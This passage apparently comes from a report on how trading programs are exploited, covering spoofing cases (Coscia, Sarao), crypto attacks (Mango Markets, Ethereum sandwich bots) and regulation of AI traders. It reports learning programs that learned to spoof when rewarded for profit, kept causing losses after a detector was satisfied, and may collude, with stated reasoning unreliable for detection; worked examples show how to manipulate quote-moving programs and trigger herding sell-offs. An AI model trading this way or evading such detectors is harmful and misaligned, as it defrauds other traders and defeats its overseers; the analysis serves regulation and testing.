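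The program moved its quotes as much after a small trade as after a large one. For example, it might bid 10.00 kroner for a share, offer to sell at 10.10, and raise both prices by 0.05 after every purchase.

1. A trader buys 5,000 shares at 10.10. The quotes move to 10.05 and 10.15.
2. The trader buys 100 shares at a time, five times, at prices that rise from 10.15 to 10.35. The bid is now 10.30.
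3. The trader sells all 5,500 shares at 10.30 and makes 1,025 kroner.

The 500 shares from the second step sell for slightly more than they cost, so pushing up the price is free. Huberman and Stanzl call this kind of round trip "price manipulation". The trades would have lost money if the quotes had moved in proportion to the size of each trade and each trade had filled at the new price.

Prosecutors argued that two Norwegian day traders "gave false and misleading signals about supply, demand and prices", according to AmCham's *Norwegian day traders cleared of wrongdoing*. Two expert witnesses testified that such trading was common practice, and the defendants argued that they were making the market more efficient by exploiting a flawed system. In 2010 a court gave both men suspended prison sentences and fines. They won on appeal, prosecutors challenged that ruling, and the Supreme Court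 cleared them in 2012, according to Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case*.

A designer therefore can't assume that the law will keep such opponents away. Detection software that looked for cancelled orders wouldn't have helped much either, because this method works through orders that fill.

### Coscia and Sarao

A Chicago jury convicted Michael Coscia, who traded copper futures, of spoofing and commodities fraud in 2015, and a judge sentenced him to three years in prison. Coscia had placed most of his orders intending that they not fill. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, about 36% of his small orders filled, compared with 0.08% of his large ones.

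Coscia argued on appeal that the law was too vague to separate his orders from the many legal orders that traders cancel. The Seventh Circuit rejected this argument in 2017, reasoning that a trader will cancel a legal order only if something happens later, while a spoofer never wants the order to fill.

The case of Navinder Sarao, who traded US stock-index futures from his parents' house in London, raises the question of how much damage one spoofer can do. On 6 May 2010 his program kept large sell orders a few price levels above the best offer and moved them whenever the price moved. That afternoon, in what is now called the flash crash, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour.

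US regulators' September 2010 report on the crash didn't mention Sarao. It emphasised a large investor's automated program, which was selling futures worth $4.1 billion without regard to price. When the authorities charged Sarao in 2015, they alleged that his orders had at times made up more than a fifth of the sell side of the order book and had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to time served and a year of home confinement.

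Sarao's guilty plea didn't settle what caused the crash. He had switched his program off shortly before the steepest part of the fall, so he was probably a contributor at most. His earlier orders could still have weakened the market by persuading other traders to sell or to stop buying. Nobody can rerun that afternoon without him, as Wang and colleagues could rerun their simulations without a spoofer, so his share of the damage remains a matter of judgement.

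### Attacks on crypto programs

The brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno targeted "sandwich" traders on the Ethereum blockchain. A sandwich trader's program watches for other people's pending purchases, buys just before one goes through, and sells just after that purchase has raised the price. To avoid being left with unwanted tokens, the program submits its orders as a bundle that should run in a fixed sequence or not at all.

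According to US prosecutors, the brothers placed bait transactions to learn what the programs would buy. They also became validators, the participants who add new blocks of transactions to the blockchain. In April 2023 they placed more bait transactions, and the programs committed about $25 million to buying thinly traded tokens. The brothers then used a flaw in the software that passes blocks to validators to see the transactions early and rearrange them. They sold their own tokens to the programs, which then could not resell them.

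The bundle protected the sandwich traders from other traders, but it relied on an unstated assumption that the validator would follow the rules. The brothers got around this protection by becoming the validator. Prosecutors called this fraud, while the defence called it a legitimate way to out-trade predatory programs. The jury couldn't agree, and the judge declared a mistrial in November 2025. Prosecutors then asked for a second trial.

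In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg attacked Mango Markets, a crypto platform that let customers borrow against the current market value of their positions. The attack required no software flaw. He used two accounts to take both sides of a contract on about 483 million of the platform's own tokens, then bought the token on the exchanges from which Mango took its price. Each one-cent rise added about $4.8 million to the value of one account. The other lost the same amount on paper, but he could abandon it. The price rose more than tenfold, and he borrowed about $110 million that he had no need to repay.

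A New York jury convicted him of fraud and market manipulation in 2024. In May 2025 the judge overturned all three convictions. The judge threw out the convictions for commodities fraud and manipulation because the conduct had too little connection with New York, and acquitted him of wire fraud because prosecutors had not proved that he made a false statement to the platform.

Eisenberg's method resembles the earlier example of a trader who buys shares to raise the value of a contract. His purchases, taken alone, may well have lost money. A threat model that assumed every trader tries to profit from each trade would have excluded his strategy.

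### How far the cases generalise

These cases show that people can work out how a trading program reacts and take money from it. They can't show how often this happens, because a case reaches court only if someone notices the conduct and contests it. Larsen gave an example that never reached court. According to AmCham, he told the *Financial Times* that the bank UBS had forgotten to set a lower price limit on one of its algorithms, so he bought some shares cheaply. UBS asked him to reverse the trade, and he declined.

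Court cases probably also over-represent crude, repetitive attacks. Coscia repeated the same cycle tens of thousands of times, which gave prosecutors plenty of evidence. A spoofer who attacked only occasionally and varied the pattern would be harder to find and convict.

In the Timber Hill, Ethereum and Mango cases, the programs followed rules that didn't change during the attack, and only the people learned. The cases therefore support the view that fixed programs are vulnerable to adaptive adversaries. They provide no direct evidence on whether an opponent can teach a learning program to trade badly, or whether a program has discovered profitable manipulation by itself in a real market.

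The exploiters also needed less information than many attackers in the experiments. Larsen and Veiby could learn Timber Hill's rule by trading with it, and the Peraire-Bueno brothers used bait to learn how their targets traded. Professional firms do something similar. Hall (2024), a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, notes in the speech *Monsters in the deep?* that some high-frequency programs submit small orders and observe the response to predict what other traders will do next.

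### Intent when a program learned the strategy

US law defines spoofing by the intent to cancel an order before it trades. In Coscia's case, prosecutors could prove intent with the fill rates and the testimony of the programmer who built the software to Coscia's instructions.

Suppose a firm deploys a trading program like the one in Byrd's *Learning Not to Spoof*, which learned to spoof when it was rewarded only for profit. The firm never asked for decoy orders, and the program's estimates of each action's value may contain nothing that corresponds to a plan to cancel them.

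The Seventh Circuit's distinction is hard to apply to such a program. At every step, it compares the value of keeping its bid with the value of cancelling it. Cancelling may have the higher value if the price has risen, and keeping the bid may if it hasn't. So the program cancels only if something happens after it places the bid, which fits the court's description of a legal order. Yet the bid may be valuable to the program mainly because it misleads other traders.

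Under the CFTC's 2013 guidance, recklessness is not enough for a spoofing charge, so a firm that carelessly released a program capable of spoofing would not meet the test. A court could more easily infer intent if the firm knows from its records that the program's large bids almost never fill and that prices move before each cancellation, and keeps it running. This gives firms some reason not to examine their programs' trading closely.

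Language-model traders might leave better evidence because they can write out their reasons. An agent that wrote "place large bids to attract buyers, then cancel" would make a prosecutor's work much easier. But Lee and Park found in pricing experiments that stated reasoning isn't a reliable way to detect collusion, and the same may be true of spoofing. It is also unclear whether the agent's stated plan would count as the firm's intent.

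### Changing the test or holding the firm responsible

One answer is to judge orders by their effect, since other traders' losses are the same whether or not someone planned them. Under civil market-abuse law in the UK and the European Union, the test is already whether orders give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, and no proof is required that anyone meant to mislead. This kind of test would cover a program that learned to spoof by trial and error.

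An effect-based test is difficult to apply because honest orders can also mislead. A market maker that posts a large bid and withdraws it after bad news has changed what other traders believe, but nobody wants to punish that. UK and EU law therefore allows a defence for legitimate reasons and accepted market practices, which brings back some of the questions about the trader's purpose. The test also requires an estimate of what the price would have been without the orders, which nobody can calculate exactly in a real market, as in Sarao's case.

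In the 2024 speech, Hall gives the other answer, which is to leave the definition alone and hold the deploying firm to its existing duties. UK regulators hold human trading managers to conduct rules, so they must ensure their algorithms comply. A manager who chooses a complex model over a simpler one can't use the complexity as an excuse, and is responsible for any difference between the model's behavior and the manager's simplified explanation of it.

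This approach is practical because nobody has to prove a neural network's state of mind. It also puts the duty on the people who can test the program before it trades, limit its actions and switch it off. In the US, a separate CFTC rule against manipulative devices covers reckless as well as intentional conduct, so authorities already have some way to pursue a reckless firm without a spoofing charge.

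But a duty to supervise works best when the firm could have recognised the problem. In Byrd's simulation, the fast traders kept losing heavily even after training had nearly eliminated the behaviour the detector flagged. A firm relying on this detector could believe in good faith that it had complied. Responsibility is also harder to assign when several programs cause the harm together, as in the simulated collusion, where each speculator used only genuine orders and no firm would have broken the spoofing rule.

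In the speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, is less confident that existing rules will be enough. Breeden points out that regulators did not design them with autonomous agents in mind and that a human is unlikely to be able to check every action, so more sophisticated governance and accountability may be needed. The speech does not propose a new test for manipulation, so it doesn't contradict Hall's view that managers should answer for their programs.

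The two approaches can also be combined. Proof of intent is a reasonable requirement for sending a person like Coscia to prison. For fines and repayment, a recklessness standard for spoofing would close most of the gap, because a firm could no longer avoid liability just by not checking how its agent trades. That standard would still require some agreement on what careful testing involves, and the poor record of tests against learned attackers in Go suggests that agreement will be hard to reach.

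### What supervisors have observed

Supervisors' observations are much less dramatic than their warnings. In a May 2024 speech, Hall described his whole argument as a thought experiment and stressed that the risks came from possible future uses, not from anything visible in the market. Trading firms were cautious. Some used deep learning to find new trading signals but then built them into simpler, more predictable programs.

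Hall also cites a survey by the Dutch regulator AFM of proprietary traders, which are firms that trade with their own money. Machine learning was already common among these firms, but they mostly used simple statistical models rather than neural networks. The models' inputs included the size and balance of the order book, recent trends and volatility. The firms' programs therefore used the same signals that spoofers distort, though few of the programs resembled the learning agents in the simulations. Most of the firms thought reinforcement learning might be promising in future.

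In October 2025, Hall told a UK parliamentary committee that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time (Les Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). The Financial Policy Committee reached a similar view on 1 April 2026. It found that firms had not yet deployed agentic tools, meaning AI that carries out chains of actions by itself, in ways that threatened the financial system as a whole (Bruce, 2026, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*). In June, Breeden added that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research.

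In November, St. Clair (2026) reported in *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* that traders expect the danger of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to keep people in work for a while. Traders have an obvious interest in believing this, and people have often underestimated how quickly AI would improve, but their view fits what supervisors found.

Even if a survey of the whole financial industry found that half of all firms already use agentic AI, there might be hardly any autonomous trading. The figure would cover every part of the business, so a firm whose agents only summarise documents or answer customers would count the same as one whose agents place orders.

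These observations don't rule out learning programs in trading. A program could take money from a few market makers for years without endangering the financial system, so its presence would be consistent with a judgement of "no systemic risk". Firms also have little reason to reveal how their most profitable programs work.

### What supervisors warn about

Hall's 2024 speech describes two imaginary programs. The first, "Val", looks for differences between an asset's price and its underlying value. Many firms might end up with similar versions of Val, and a small price change could then switch them all from buying to selling. The second, "Flo", predicts what other traders will do. Flo might learn that it earns the most when markets are unstable, and so learn to make shocks worse. This incentive could stay hidden on ordinary days and appear only in a crisis.

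Hall relied partly on Dou and colleagues' simulations of collusion, so that part of the warning is not independent evidence. The concerns had changed little by November 2026, when Hall warned that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (Business Quarter, 2026) describes the committee's related concern about agents at different institutions responding to similar information.

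The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, says that AI agents have become more sophisticated since July and that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control individual agents and groups of agents. The report links these developments to cyber and operational risks. The developments make the warnings about trading more plausible, but they are not examples of agents manipulating a market.

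### Testing for herding and for exploitation

Bruce reports that the Bank rejected a parliamentary committee's criticism that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach. Breeden explains that it is experimenting with simulations to find out which features of an agent's design cause herding, working with the Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, a body owned by central banks. The simulations could also test possible remedies, such as building public-policy goals into agents or stopping trading across the market when faulty models cause a collapse.

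Herding can happen without an adversary, but an adversary can also exploit it. Suppose a share trades at $40, and every 1,000 shares sold lower the price by 10 cents, while every 1,000 bought raise it by 10 cents. Ten programs each hold 1,000 shares and sell them if the price falls to $39.50. A trader borrows 5,000 shares and sells them at an average of $39.75, which pushes the price down to $39.50. All ten programs then sell, and the price drops to $38.50. The trader buys back the 5,000 shares at an average of $38.75 and makes $5,000.

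If the programs' limits were spaced a dollar apart from $39.50 downwards, only the first would sell. The price would fall to $39.40, and the trader would make just $500. The example leaves out fees and other buyers, but it shows why a test for herding is relevant to exploitation. Such a test could miss the problem if it didn't include a trader who searches for the trigger, because the price might never reach $39.50 and the ten programs would look stable.

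Hall's 2024 proposals come closer to testing for exploitation. Hall wants stress scenarios built with adversarial techniques, since a neural network may react sharply to a small change, and wants the tests to examine how a program responds to the market as well as whether it makes money. A firm could give the simulated attacker a full copy of its program, which a real opponent would rarely have.

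Hall also wants testing to continue after deployment. A program that keeps learning may unlearn the rules it was trained to follow, and other agents may influence what it learns. A successful test therefore covers only the version tested, and the program can start to change with an opponent's next order.
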